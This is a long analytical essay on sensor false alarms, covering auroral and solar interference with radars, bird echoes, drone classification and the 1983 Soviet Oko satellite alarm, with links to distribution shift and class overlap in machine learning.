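An aurora forms when charged particles from space strike the upper atmosphere, mostly at heights of 100 km or more, and knock electrons off the atoms there. The free electrons move easily along the Earth's magnetic field lines but not across them, so differences in their density even out along the field and persist across it. This leaves long, thin structures lined up with the field, which reflect radio waves. The echo is strongest when the radar beam crosses the structures at nearly a right angle and they lie about half a wavelength apart, because at that spacing the reflections add up. For BMEWS, which operated at about 440 megahertz, that spacing is 34 cm.

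The need for a right angle determines which radars have the problem. In the auroral zone, the field lines are steep but not quite vertical, and they lean towards the south as they rise. A beam sent horizontally to the north reaches a height of 110 km after nearly 1,200 km. Because the earth curves away beneath it, the beam is by then climbing at about 11 degrees to the local horizontal. It meets the field lines at a right angle if they lean 11 degrees from the vertical, as they roughly do for a radar in New England pointing towards Quebec. Thule is much nearer the magnetic pole and its radar pointed outwards, at field lines leaning away from it, so its beams would have missed the right angle by more than 11 degrees. By the same geometry, the BMEWS sites in Alaska and England, which pointed north into the auroral zone, were more exposed to auroral echoes.

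Auroral structures also move, typically at several hundred metres a second, because electric fields drive the electrons through the heavier ions. *Radar Development at Lincoln Laboratory* (Delaney and Ward, 2000) describes how engineers in the 1950s relied on moving-target filters to separate aircraft from buildings, waves and birds. These filters reject whatever stands still or moves slowly, so they let auroral echoes through. Different parts of an aurora move at different speeds, and a filter that rejected all of them would also reject aircraft. A missile travelling at several kilometres a second is easier to distinguish from an aurora by its Doppler shift, if its echo is strong enough to detect.

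### What designers measured and what they did

Lincoln Laboratory built three radars just to study the aurora, according to Ferranti (2000) in *Widgets and Wonders*. The largest, which began work in 1958 on the Massachusetts coast, transmitted at 425 and 675 megahertz simultaneously through one 60-foot dish, so researchers could compare how the same aurora reflected both frequencies. Auroral echoes weaken as the frequency rises, but the laboratory had been moving its aircraft-detection radars to lower frequencies, partly because rain and birds return weaker echoes there, as Ward and Naka (2000) explain in *Long-Range UHF Radars for Ground Control of Airborne Interceptors*. Lower frequencies therefore reduced clutter from rain and birds but increased clutter from the aurora.

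Delaney and Ward say that radars looking for missiles over the Arctic often encounter auroral echoes. The Prince Albert Radar Laboratory in Saskatchewan, Canada, studied these echoes with an 84-foot dish of the same family as the BMEWS trackers. Researchers in Ottawa ran two other radars, at 488 and 944 megahertz, almost continuously from May 1959 to April 1961. *The Occurrence and Characteristics of Radar Auroral Echoes* describes how they aimed the antennas so that the beams would cross the Earth's magnetic field lines as close to right angles as possible. They recorded the strength, range and frequency spectrum of the echoes, and measured the magnetic disturbance on the ground below.

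Magnetic measurements could help because auroral echoes come and go with magnetic activity. *Environmental Studies for Radar Operations in the Auroral Zone, Part I* (1962) compared radar echoes from above Barrow, Alaska, with natural electric currents in the ground there, which follow changes in the magnetic field, and found a high correlation. A warning centre could therefore use a simple instrument to tell when auroral clutter was likely, but not whether a particular echo came from the aurora.

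A radar can avoid clutter by ignoring the areas where it occurs, but it then detects nothing there. For a missile-warning radar facing north, those areas could include the sky it was meant to watch.

In Ray's account, BMEWS's tracking radars were meant to provide a second check that would reduce false alarms, as well as data on real missiles. A tracker can follow one object long enough to show whether it keeps to a missile's path, which a patch of aurora would not do. But the Defense Department had capped spending on the first two sites and the NORAD display at $822.7 million. To stay within the limit, planners postponed the trackers and reduced the search radars' fans from three to two, so Thule began operating without a tracker.

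Auroral clutter is a more serious problem for over-the-horizon radars, which use frequencies of roughly 3 to 30 megahertz. The ionosphere, the electrically charged part of the upper atmosphere, bends these signals back towards the ground, so the radars can detect aircraft thousands of kilometres away. The bending also means that the beam can meet the magnetic field at a right angle over a much larger area than a straight beam could. In addition, the ground around the aircraft returns a huge echo.

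Cobra Mist, an American radar of this type on the English North Sea coast, had to pick out aircraft from ground echoes 80 to 90 decibels stronger, or 100 million to a billion times as strong. Earlier radars had managed little more than 60 decibels, a factor of a million, according to Fowle, Key and colleagues. Noise spoiled Cobra Mist's performance, and nobody had found the source when the programme closed in 1973. Engineers had considered auroral and meteor echoes, but they also found faults in the equipment. Cobra Mist is therefore poor evidence of what an aurora can do, though it shows how hard it can be to tell a changed background from a defective radar.

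American researchers also measured the auroral background. *Polar Fox II* (Campbell, Katz and Patton, 1971) describes a system that Raytheon built to collect data on auroral clutter, with a transmitter and receiver in northern Maine and beacons in Iceland, in southern Greenland and at Thule. Two decades later, Choi, Weijers and colleagues used a radar with finer resolution in *High Resolution Auroral Clutter Mapping Using the Verona Ava Linear Array Radar*. Resolution matters because an aurora fills the whole area that the radar examines at once, while an aircraft occupies a single point. Halving that area therefore halves the auroral echo without weakening the aircraft's echo.

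Auroral clutter has become a current problem again because Canada announced in March 2025 that it would work with Australia on an over-the-horizon radar to watch the Arctic. Australia's existing radars face north over Indonesia and the seas around it, far from any aurora, so their record provides little evidence of how well the design would cope with auroral clutter.

### A threshold that follows the background

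A threshold set for a quiet sky fails quickly when the background rises. In the textbook case from the first section, where the false-alarm probability P is e^(−λ), doubling the noise halves λ, the ratio of threshold to noise:

new P = e^(−λ/2) = √P

A false-alarm probability of one in a million becomes one in a thousand if the noise doubles. If the noise rises tenfold, the probability becomes the tenth root of its original value, or about one in four.

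A threshold set by hand to be high enough for the aurora would be needlessly high for the rest of the sky, so radar engineers make the threshold follow the background, a method called constant false-alarm rate (CFAR) processing. In the simplest version, the radar divides the range into short cells and tests them one at a time. For each test, it averages the power in, say, 16 neighbouring cells, eight nearer and eight farther away, and multiplies the average by a fixed number, α, to get the threshold. If the noise doubles everywhere, the threshold doubles too and the false-alarm rate doesn't change.

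This has a price, because an average over a few cells may by chance come out too low, and α has to allow for that. With N neighbouring cells and the same textbook noise, the false-alarm probability is

P = (1 + α/N)^(−N)

For P to be one in a million with 16 cells, α has to be about 21.9. If the average noise were known exactly, 13.8 would be enough. So even on a quiet night, the adaptive threshold is nearly 60 per cent higher than it would otherwise need to be, which makes the radar miss some weak echoes.

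CFAR also assumes that the neighbouring cells contain no targets and have the same background as the cell under test. The second assumption fails at the edge of an aurora. Suppose the auroral echoes are 100 times as strong as the receiver noise, and the radar is testing the first cell inside the aurora. Eight neighbours are in the aurora and eight are in clear sky, so their average is only about half the true background. This has much the same effect as doubling the noise under a fixed threshold, and the false-alarm probability rises from one in a million to about one in 1,100.

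In the first cell outside the aurora, the opposite error can occur, because the eight auroral neighbours raise the threshold about fiftyfold, which can hide a real aircraft. Another aircraft among the neighbours also raises the threshold, so aircraft flying close together can mask each other. CFAR also does not reject a compact echo from the wrong object, such as the moon's echo at Thule, which would have stood out from its surroundings just as a missile's would.

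A changing background makes noisy skies more common, but whether this counts as covariate shift depends on what the designers chose to measure. If the input x is the raw strength of the signal, the right answer for a given x also changes, which covariate shift rules out. A reading 14 times the usual average noise is very unlikely to be noise on a quiet night, but once the noise has doubled, noise alone produces such a reading about 1,100 times as often. If x is instead the ratio of the signal to its surroundings, a given ratio means much the same on both nights, and most of the shift disappears. CFAR works because it measures the background along with the target, and learned models of radar background extend the same idea to more complicated clutter.

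Engineers also built protection of this kind against deliberate jamming. Ferranti describes the Clarke-Dicke Fix, which Lincoln Laboratory made in 1958 for the Army's Nike Ajax air-defence radar. It cut all incoming signals to the same strength across a wide band of frequencies, then passed them through a narrow filter. The filter removed most of the jamming noise, which was spread over the whole band, but let through echoes of the radar's own pulse. The display stayed readable and still showed strong targets, but the device could not recover weak ones. It should have worked similarly against noise from the sun, which is also spread over a wide band.

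### The sun as a jammer

A solar radio burst reaches the antenna directly, independently of the radar's own pulses. It keeps arriving between pulses, so it raises the background at every range in the direction of the sun. With a fixed threshold, this can produce a line of false targets pointing at the sun. An adaptive threshold rises because the neighbouring cells are equally noisy, so the radar misses real targets instead. Because an echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, a thousandfold increase in noise cuts the range at which the radar can detect a given target by a factor of 5.6. With either kind of threshold, people may notice a problem but misidentify its cause.

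In February 1942, British forces mistook solar noise for German jamming. They had good reason to suspect the Germans. Three large German warships left Brest on the night of 11–12 February and escaped through the English Channel. IEEE AESS's *The History Column* (2025) reports that the Germans had been jamming Britain's coastal radars, and had increased the noise gradually over several weeks so that nobody would notice. After the escape, J. S. Hey, a physicist in the British Army's operational research group, was assigned to trace the source of any jamming.

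On 26 and 27 February, Army radar operators reported severe interference. It stopped at nightfall and its source seemed to move, so some people suspected a jammer on an aircraft. The astronomer Bernard Lovell recalled in an interview with Web of Stories that the question was settled when people noticed that only radars pointing towards the sun were affected. Hey checked with the Royal Observatory and learned that a very active group of sunspots was crossing the sun's disc.

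The accounts disagree about the date of the solar noise. *The 59th Karl Jansky Lecture* (2025) puts it on 12 February, the day of the warships' escape. The later date is more convincing, because Lovell also remembered a gap of a few weeks between the real jamming and the solar noise.

Some of Hey's colleagues didn't believe it. They treated the sun as a hot body, calculated its radio output from its temperature, and got an answer far too small to matter. *Solar Radiations in the 4–6 Metre Radio Wave-Length Band* (Hey, 1946), delayed by wartime secrecy, reported about 100,000 times the power expected from a perfect radiator at 6,000 K. The colleagues' calculation was correct for heat, but it left out the radio waves that solar eruptions generate in other ways. Coastal radars in Britain, Europe and New Zealand had also occasionally shown strong noise, often at sunrise or sunset, according to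 *Early Australian Optical and Radio Observations of Centaurus A* (2010).

A similar misunderstanding in May 1967 could have been far more dangerous. *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event* (Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues, 2016) reports that a solar radio burst on 23 May reached 373,000 solar flux units at 606 megahertz. (The quiet sun gives about 75 units near 1,000 megahertz.) The sun was in view of all three BMEWS sites, and the Air Force took the interference for jamming, which commanders regarded as a possible act of war. Air Force solar forecasters then persuaded senior officers at NORAD that the sun was the likely cause, and the bombers stayed on the ground. The burst is much better documented than the crisis, although nobody measured the sun at 440 megahertz. The account of what happened at NORAD relies heavily on participants' memories, including those of some of the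 paper's authors, and on memorial tributes to the forecasters' commander. Some bomber crews apparently got as far as the runway, but EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* says that no detailed accounts exist of what each base did.

In 1967, noise apparently made the radars less useful. An Air Force weather history quoted by Knipp and colleagues describes a different problem on 15 July 2002. After a strong solar flare, a NORAD radar site confirmed that it had "painted multiple inbounds", meaning it had displayed several incoming targets that weren't there. Forecasters had already issued a warning because of the flare. So a burst can hide real targets or produce false ones, and a commander who knows only that the sun is active can't tell which is happening.

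### Sweden in November 2015

On 4 November 2015, Swedish air traffic controllers lost reliable radar information and had to restrict flights over the south of the country. The affected radars were secondary radars, which rely on replies from aircraft rather than on reflections. They send a coded signal at 1,030 megahertz, and a transponder on the aircraft replies at 1,090 megahertz with the aircraft's identity and altitude.

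Marqué, Klein and colleagues (2018) report in *Solar radio emission as a disturbance of aeronautical radionavigation* that several Swedish stations displayed ghost aircraft in straight lines towards the sun, which was low in the sky, from 14:19 to 14:34 GMT and again from 14:47 to 14:50. The false replies overloaded some stations, which then lost or delayed the tracks of real aircraft. The paper doesn't explain how the noise produced false replies. Presumably the rapidly flickering burst sometimes contained pulses with the spacing that the receivers expected.

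Ghost aircraft appeared in Belgium and Norway at about the same time but did not disrupt traffic. Belgium's control software correctly filtered them out, and in Norway the older type of secondary radar was more affected than the newer one. The same burst thus had quite different effects depending on the receiving equipment and its software.

Marqué and colleagues found that the two periods of radar trouble coincided almost exactly with two peaks of solar radio emission around 1,000 megahertz, which they calculated at more than 100,000 solar flux units. The first public explanation wrongly blamed disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field. *Solar storm knocks out flight control systems in Sweden* (2015), a news report from the same day, quoted the aviation authority as giving that explanation. The magnetic storm that day was minor, of a strength that occurs about 1,700 times in each solar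 cycle.

They also checked whether the burst was strong enough to interfere with secondary radars. Manufacturers and authorities don't publish the details of these radars, so the paper uses generic figures. At the peak, a radar pointing at the sun would have received noise about 34 decibels above a cautious limit for interference, or about 2,500 times the limit. Even the quiet sun comes close to that limit. The strength of the noise, together with the timing and direction of the ghost aircraft, is strong evidence that the burst caused them.

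In the news report, a spokesman for the authority said that flights had disappeared from the screens for about an hour, until 16:30 GMT, but by 15:30 the burst had faded and the sun had set over southern Sweden. He may have been describing how long the restrictions lasted rather than the interference.

Routine solar monitoring would not have warned the controllers. The US Air Force's monitoring network measured about 5,800 units at 1,415 megahertz and 1,000 units at 610 megahertz, on either side of the radars' band. Those figures looked unremarkable because the burst was extremely strong only between about 700 and 1,220 megahertz. To detect a change in a sensor's background, a monitor has to measure it in the band that the sensor uses.

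Bursts above 100,000 units in a nearby band occurred about once every 23 months over a 40-year survey. But they matter most to an air traffic radar when the sun is near the horizon. Marqué and colleagues allow two hours at dawn and two at dusk, a sixth of the day, and so estimate that a given place would be exposed about once in 11 or 12 years. The Swedish authority had recorded milder disturbances in 1999 and 2003. Nobody can yet forecast such bursts, but with continuous measurements across the radar bands, controllers could at least know during a burst that the noise was coming from the sun.

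## Bird flocks and the cost of filtering them out

A bird returns a compact echo that moves against its surroundings, much as an aircraft's does, whereas a burst of solar noise raises the background across a whole sector of a radar's view. Engineers had known about bird echoes since the Second World War, and the builders of the DEW Line designed one of its radars specifically to reject them, but birds still set off that radar's alarms.

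### Gannets, starlings and angels

In the spring of 1940 an experimental radar at Christchurch, on the south coast of England, detected gulls. In *Watching Migration by Radar*, the ornithologist Lack believes this was the first time anyone definitely identified radar echoes as birds. Seabirds became a serious nuisance in September 1941, when the armed forces began using sets with a wavelength of 10 cm. Coastal sets with a wavelength of 150 cm had already shown unidentified echoes, and Lack has no doubt that some came from large birds.

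Lack and Varley (1945), in *Detection of Birds by Radar*, describe how Varley confirmed the cause at Dover that September, when visual checks showed that echoes on a working radar came from gannets flying alone over the sea. The Army's operational research group, which also traced the solar noise of 1942, put the finding in a secret report, and the public learned of it only in 1945. In the meantime, birds caused at least one scare when flying bombs kept disturbing a large starling roost and the starlings' echoes led people to suspect that the Germans had invented a new form of jamming.

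Research on bird echoes languished for more than a decade after the 1945 publication. Late in that period, more powerful radars in Britain and the United States regularly showed migrating birds. The operators didn't recognize them, and the scientists who investigated attributed the echoes, known as "angels", to some unknown effect of the weather. In 1957, Sutter in Zurich and Harper in England independently showed that angels were migrating birds.

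Experts missed this even though the explanation was already in print. The wartime sets had usually detected only large birds, which observers could check by eye, whereas many of the angels were small songbirds passing at night or too high to see. Lack found that even by day the migration visible from the ground could differ in number, and sometimes in direction, from what was passing overhead.

Once people knew what angels were, they could partly predict them. Lack found that spring departures from East Anglia were heavy in warm, clear weather with light winds. At night the echoes over the sea usually peaked between nine and ten o'clock, and on one March night they reached 130 miles from the station. But a forecast of heavy migration is not enough to identify a particular echo. On Lack's displays, a single bird looked the same as a small flock, and different species looked alike.

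### The Flutter radar

The DEW Line's main radars stood about 100 nautical miles apart, so an aircraft halfway between two stations could pass undetected below about 2,000 feet, or 4,000 feet over smooth ground. Lincoln Laboratory designed the AN/FPS-23, known as the Flutter radar, to close this gap. It had to cover the lowest part of the sky, where it was also likely to detect birds.

The Flutter radar had its transmitter at one site and its receiver at another. Canadian engineers were already testing such a system with the two antennas pointed at each other, because an aircraft crossing the line between them scatters a strong signal forward into the receiver. According to Naka and Ward, the engineers at Lincoln Laboratory thought this arrangement would detect too many low-flying birds.

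The problem comes from having the transmitter and receiver at separate sites. The Doppler shift then depends on how quickly the total length of the path from transmitter to object to receiver changes. A bird flying along the line between the sites approaches one as fast as it leaves the other, so the total length stays the same and the shift is zero. A bird on the line beyond either site, flying towards both, shortens both parts of the path and produces the largest shift.

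For an object flying straight across the line, Naka and Ward give a formula that amounts to

f = (v/λ) × (y/R₁ + y/R₂)

where v is the object's speed, λ is the wavelength, y is its distance from the line, and R₁ and R₂ are its distances from the two sites. Their example has sites 30 miles apart, a wavelength of 75 cm and an aircraft flying at 400 miles an hour at 5,000 feet. If the aircraft crosses halfway between the sites, the formula gives a shift of about 150 hertz when it is five miles from the line, but only 16 hertz at half a mile. A bird flying at 40 miles an hour, five miles from the line, produces about 15 hertz. Close to the line, then, a fast aircraft can have the same Doppler shift as a slow bird farther out.

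The engineers therefore angled the antennas away from the line, so that the radar covered areas where aircraft would produce large shifts. They then added a high-pass filter, which blocks low frequencies. If the filter blocked everything below 50 hertz (Naka and Ward don't give the actual figure), it would remove a bird flying at 40 miles an hour on any course, because the bird could never produce more than 48 hertz. The aircraft in the example would stay above 50 hertz until it was about a mile and a half from the line.

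The Air Force deployed 60 of these radars. Birds and bush pilots flying through the beams caused many false alarms, and the radars went out of use after a few years. Naka and Ward don't count the alarms or explain how the birds got past the filter, but the geometry suggests two ways. First, a tailwind of 40 miles an hour raises the same bird's ground speed to 80, and its shift can then reach 95 hertz. Second, a bird a mile from a site returns about 60 times as much signal as it would halfway along the line, and a flock returns even more.

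Raising the cut-off to 100 hertz would have removed even the bird with the tailwind. It would also have removed most signals from a light aircraft flying at 100 miles an hour, which can't produce a shift of more than 119 hertz on any course. Filtering out the bush pilots might have been welcome. The radar correctly detected their aircraft, and the alarms were false only because the aircraft were not bombers. But a bomber flying nearly parallel to the line also produces a small shift, so a higher cut-off would have delayed or lost some of the detections the radar was built to make.

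### Swans over Turkey

A more famous bird alarm occurred during the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt and the Soviet Union threatened to intervene. In the usual version, which Phillips gives in *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started Accidental Nuclear War*, NORAD received four reports on the night of 5 November: unidentified aircraft over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British Canberra bomber shot down over Syria, and the Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. All four had innocent explanations, and the aircraft over Turkey were a flight of swans.

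NORAD did not exist until 1957, so at least that detail is wrong. A 1974 history by CNA, a research centre that works for the US Navy, is a better source for the messages because it cites naval signals by date and time. On the afternoon of 6 November, the Navy's headquarters for the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean asked for any confirmation of a telephone report from Ankara. The British government had heard that jet aircraft were flying over Turkey and that the Royal Air Force was on alert. So there was a report of aircraft over Turkey, but it came a day later than in Phillips's version and described the aircraft as jets.

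The other messages didn't all arrive on one night either. CNA dates the news of the Canberra to 8 November, and places reports about Soviet warships and the Turkish straits on several days from the 4th to the 8th. Phillips says that mechanical problems forced the Canberra down, but Maloney (2026), in *A hammer on a gigantic pistol being pulled back*, writes that it was shot down, so at least one of the four innocent explanations looks doubtful. The evidence against Soviet fighters in Syria is firmer. According to *Suez Crisis*, a declassified history by the US National Security Agency, President Eisenhower sent U-2 spy planes to look for them on 6 November, and by noon the planes had found none at Syrian bases.

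Neither CNA nor Maloney mentions swans in describing those days. Phillips relied on Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* where accounts disagreed, but cites no source for the swans. Swans could well have been flying over Turkey in November, but they fly at roughly a tenth of the speed of a jet, so anyone following them on radar for a few minutes should have noticed the difference. None of these accounts shows that a radar was involved. Since only the report of jets is well supported, the story is poor evidence about how warning sensors handle birds.

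### When two classes overlap

The Flutter radar's difficulty is an example of class overlap, where two kinds of object produce the same measurements. If some birds and some targets have the same speed and echo size, no rule based only on those two measurements can separate them.

Small drones make this a current problem. *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats using Radars* (Khawaja, Ezuma and colleagues, 2022) describes drones as small, low and slow, like birds, and lists a top speed of 29 metres a second for drones with rotors. One popular model has a measured radar cross-section of about 0.01 square metres, less than a thousandth of the figure Naka and Ward use for a B-29.

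Imagine a radar that measures only speed. Suppose, for illustration, that birds average 12 metres a second and drones 18, and that both sets of speeds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4. The radar reports everything above a chosen speed as a drone. Out of 1,000 birds and 100 drones, it would make these errors:

| Speed threshold (metres a second) | Birds reported as drones | Drones missed |
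|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | 691 | 2 |
| 15 | 227 | 23 |
| 20 | 23 | 69 |

No speed threshold removes all the birds without losing some of the drones. A second measurement helps somewhat. If echo size separated birds from drones as well as speed does, and varied independently of it, the best rule combining the two would misclassify about 14 per cent of each group, compared with 23 per cent for speed alone. Statisticians call the error rate of the best possible rule the Bayes error. More training examples can bring a classifier closer to that limit but not below it, unless they include a new measurement.

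This problem differs from distribution shift because the training data may include thousands of birds exactly like those the classifier has to handle in use. Thule's designers could have dealt with the moon if they had anticipated its echoes, whereas the Flutter radar's designers did anticipate birds.

Distribution shift can still make the overlap produce more false alarms. On a night of heavy migration, ten times as many birds might pass the radar while the number of drones stays the same, which is a label shift. With the threshold at 15 metres a second, the share of drone reports that are correct would fall from about one in four to one in thirty. The birds' speed can also change. If a tailwind made the original 1,000 birds 4 metres a second faster, the radar would report 599 of them as drones instead of 227.

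### The balloon of 2023

A filter strict enough to prevent most false alarms can also remove real threats without anyone noticing. In late January and early February 2023, a large Chinese balloon crossed North America, and an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. Two days later, General Glen VanHerck, who commanded NORAD, admitted that the command had failed to detect earlier balloons of the same kind.

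NORAD then changed its radar settings. VanHerck told reporters on 12 February that the radars use velocity gates, which discard echoes below a chosen speed. The gates keep birds and weather off the operators' screens, but they can also discard a balloon drifting slowly with the wind. After NORAD loosened the gates, its radars picked up more small, slow objects. Between 10 and 12 February, American fighters shot down three of them, over Alaska, the Yukon and Lake Huron. President Biden said on 16 February that they were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers.

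The looser filter and operators' closer watch after the first balloon could explain the rise in detections without any increase in the number of objects in the sky, though it is hard to say how much each contributed. The looser setting would have made a balloon like the first one easier to detect, but it also gave NORAD a stream of harmless objects to identify when commanders had good reason to take each one seriously.

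### Telling a bird from a drone

A better solution than moving the threshold is to measure something that differs more between birds and drones. The most useful difference is how their parts move. A bird's wings and a drone's rotors add their own Doppler shifts to the body's, in a pattern engineers call micro-Doppler.

For a single radar, the Doppler shift is 2v/λ, where v is the target's speed towards or away from the radar and λ is the wavelength. If a drone's rotor blades are 12 cm long and turn 100 times a second, their tips move at about 75 metres a second. On a radar with a wavelength of 3 cm, the blade echoes spread up to 5,000 hertz on either side of the body's echo. A large bird that beats its wings five times a second, with the tips swinging 30 cm either way, has a top wing speed of about 9 metres a second. Its echo spreads by about 630 hertz, in a pattern that repeats five times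 a second. The two patterns are easy to tell apart, even if the bird and the drone travel at the same speed.

But the radar has to be able to record these patterns. To measure shifts of 5,000 hertz in both directions without ambiguity, it has to send at least 10,000 pulses a second, while the DEW Line's search radars sent 400. It also has to stay pointed at the bird for at least one wing-beat, here a fifth of a second, which is difficult for an antenna that sweeps quickly round the sky. A drone's blades also return much less energy than its body. If they return a hundredth as much, the radar can detect them only within about a third of the distance at which it detects the drone, because an echo weakens with the fourth power of distance. So at long range, where an early decision would be most useful, speed and echo size may be the only ways to tell a drone from a bird. Some objects also lack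 the expected pattern, because a gliding bird doesn't beat its wings and the body of a fixed-wing drone can hide its propeller.

Impressive laboratory results can be hard to reproduce at a real site. Khawaja and colleagues describe an experiment that measured the echoes of six types of drone at two frequencies, in a chamber that absorbs stray reflections, and tested fifteen classification algorithms on them. The algorithms had to tell one drone from another, so even a perfect score would not show that they could filter out birds. In a city, buildings block the radar's view of low-flying drones, and cars, pedestrians and other aircraft add moving clutter. A classifier trained at one site may also have learned the habits of local birds or the echoes of local buildings. Engineers have to test it at sites that supplied none of its training data to find out how much it depends on these local patterns.

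Cameras have a similar problem with distance. A camera with an image 3,840 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view covers a width of about 1,150 metres at one kilometre. A drone 35 cm across fills roughly one pixel, and so does a bird of the same size. With a 5-degree view, each would be about 15 pixels wide, but something else, often a radar, has to aim the camera.

Another method is to listen for the radio link between a drone and its pilot. A bird has no such link, so a control signal is good evidence of a drone. The lack of a signal is much weaker evidence of a bird, because a drone flying autonomously may not transmit anything, as Khawaja and colleagues point out.

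People also find the task hard. In late 2024 residents of New Jersey and neighbouring states reported thousands of mysterious drones at night. The FBI received more than 5,000 reports, of which about 100 produced leads worth following. On 16 December the FBI and three other federal bodies said that the sightings included lawful drones, aeroplanes, helicopters and stars. The witnesses were mostly looking at points of light in the dark. They had no reliable way to judge how far away the lights were, so they could not work out the size or speed of what they saw.

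## Sunlight glint in 1983: a rare alignment that defeated a sound design

The designers of the Soviet Union's launch-detection satellites knew that sunlit clouds could look like missiles, and they chose an unusual viewing angle to avoid this confusion. Even so, shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, the system falsely reported five missile launches from the United States. The usual explanation is that high clouds produced glint, a brief, mirror-like reflection of sunlight. Sunlight probably did cause the false alarm, but the evidence that the reflection was mirror-like is weak.

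### Looking past the edge of the earth

The system, called Oko (Russian for "eye"), used satellites that viewed the American missile fields from the side. Each satellite was about seven Earth radii from the planet's centre, and its line of sight to the fields just grazed the Earth's surface. A missile launched there soon rose above the edge of the Earth, where the satellite could detect its hot exhaust against black space instead of bright cloud.

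This works only while the satellite is low in the sky as seen from the missile. Podvig (1994), in *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System*, gives the limit as an angle α above the horizontal:

cos α = (R + cloud height) / (R + burnout height)

R is the earth's radius, 6,378 km, and burnout is the point where the missile's engines stop. If the satellite is higher than α, the line from the satellite through the missile continues into the cloud tops. With clouds at 10 km and burnout at 200 km, α is about 14 degrees.

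Each satellite orbited the earth twice a day on a long ellipse and had a suitable view of the missile fields for about six hours. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, calculates that four satellites could have covered the fields round the clock. The design allowed for nine, mainly so that several could watch at once and the sun would be less likely to blind them all.

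Sources disagree about the highest point of the satellite's orbit. Forden and colleagues put it 32,000 km above northern Europe, while Podvig's 1994 paper puts it 39,700 km above North Africa. Both give a period of 12 hours, which by Kepler's laws fits Podvig's altitude better. With a high point of 32,000 km and the low point of 1,200 km that Forden and colleagues give, an orbit would take only about 9.6 hours. Seen from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, a satellite at the position Podvig gives would be almost exactly on the horizon, to the north-east.

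The air also protected the detectors from reflected sunlight, because they probably used an infrared band that air absorbs. Light leaving the ground along the horizon crosses nearly forty times as much air as light going straight up, so very little sunlight reflected from the ground or from low cloud would have reached the satellite.

High cloud was harder to exclude. At 2.7 micrometres, the shorter of the two likely wavelengths, the satellite could detect a missile's exhaust once the missile reached 10–15 km. Ice clouds also form at those heights, and air thin enough to transmit the exhaust's infrared light will also transmit much of the sunlight the clouds reflect. Careful aiming could not fully solve this. Podvig estimates that the telescope had to cover a strip about 0.1 degree deep at the earth's edge, or roughly 80 km at that distance, so a small aiming error would have brought the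 cloud tops into view.

At the other likely wavelength, 4.3 micrometres, the air would have hidden any ordinary cloud, so the glint explanation depends on the shorter one.

### The reconstruction

Forden and colleagues reconstruct the alarm from the satellite's orbit and the position of the sun. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was just reaching the highest point of its orbit. It was night in northern Europe and day in Montana. According to their article, a line from the satellite through Malmstrom would have reached the sun when the alarm sounded.

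They then suppose that scattered high clouds lay above Malmstrom. A cloud normally reflects sunlight in every direction, so only a little goes towards any one satellite. Near the autumn equinox, they argue, the angles were right for the clouds to act as mirrors. One cloud after another reflected sunlight towards the satellite, and the computer reported one launch, then a second, and eventually five.

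Such a reflection could be bright enough. High clouds consist of ice, and flat ice crystals tend to stay level as they fall, so they can reflect sunlight like a mirror. A perfect mirror reflecting the sun would look about 46,000 times as bright as a white surface of the same size under an overhead sun. Real crystals wobble and fill only part of a cloud, but even a thousandth of the mirror's brightness would make the cloud look dozens of times brighter than the white surface.

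The designers relied on the air to absorb sunlight and on clouds to scatter it. The reconstruction also shows how a high ice cloud could have defeated both protections, since it has little water vapour above it to absorb sunlight and may reflect like a mirror. Multiplying separate estimates of the two risks would have made the combination look much less likely than it was.

The geometry is less convincing. It was just after midnight in Moscow and early afternoon in Montana, where the sun was about 40 degrees above the horizon. Cosmos 1382 was low in the sky as seen from Malmstrom, so a straight line from the satellite through the base would have pointed close to the opposite horizon, far below the sun. Someone at the base facing the satellite in the north-east would have had the sun high behind their right shoulder.

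To reach the satellite, the sunlight would have had to turn through about 45 degrees. Level crystals would have sent it into the sky at 40 degrees, well above the satellite, so the crystals would have had to tilt by roughly 35 degrees. Level mirrors could have reflected the sun to Cosmos 1382 that afternoon, but only from a patch of the Atlantic off New England, some 3,500 km from Malmstrom.

This doesn't rule out sunlight. Clouds scatter more light forwards than sideways even when they don't act as mirrors, and the sun was beyond the missile field as seen from the satellite. But the exact alignment the article describes can't have occurred, and without it there is less reason to think the clouds produced a glint.

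### What the Soviet evidence supports

Forden and colleagues themselves call the cloud explanation a guess. Weather observations from Montana could test it, but their article has none.

Better evidence that sunlight caused the alarm comes from the Soviet side. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that a computer algorithm raised the alarm and that the operators' visual picture did not confirm it. A high-level commission investigated and reportedly found that the software had processed the signal wrongly in difficult lighting. Podvig takes this from a 1993 memoir by Yuri Votintsev, a retired Soviet general. The memoir appeared seven years before the article by Forden and colleagues, so Votintsev can't have borrowed their theory. But it is one man's recollection, published a decade after the event, and Podvig warns that hardly any documents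 about such accidents are available.

Podvig's 2002 history also attributes the false alarm to software that could not handle reflected sunlight. It cites a paper by Forden for the analysis, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

The software-fault and glint explanations are compatible, because a bright reflection causes an alarm only if the computer mistakes it for a missile. Each satellite carried several smaller telescopes besides the main one, and these probably supplied the wide view that the operators checked. If so, the system was collecting information that could have helped reject the signal, but the algorithm either didn't use it or gave it too little weight.

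The accounts also differ on how many satellites there were. Forden and colleagues write that the Soviet Union had placed nine in orbit to take turns. Podvig counts seven working satellites in September 1983 and dates the full set of nine to June 1987. Podvig's figure is better supported because it comes from a record of when each satellite stopped correcting its orbit.

According to Chatham House, a London research institute, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, found that readings from other Oko satellites matched the warning, and poor weather prevented a visual check. A mirror-like reflection is narrow and would be unlikely to reach several widely spaced satellites at once, so agreement between them would point to a fault in the shared software. But Chatham House based its account mainly on interviews with Petrov, and Podvig says the operators made the visual check and found nothing. The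 reported agreement between satellites is too uncertain to settle whether sun glint or a software fault caused the alarm.

The date, the five reports and the fact of an investigation are well established. Sunlight as the cause is likely. The high clouds are a reasonable guess, and their acting as mirrors is the weakest part of the story. (How near the alarm came to starting a war is a separate question, and Podvig thinks that people have exaggerated the danger.)

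### A rare case or a changed distribution?

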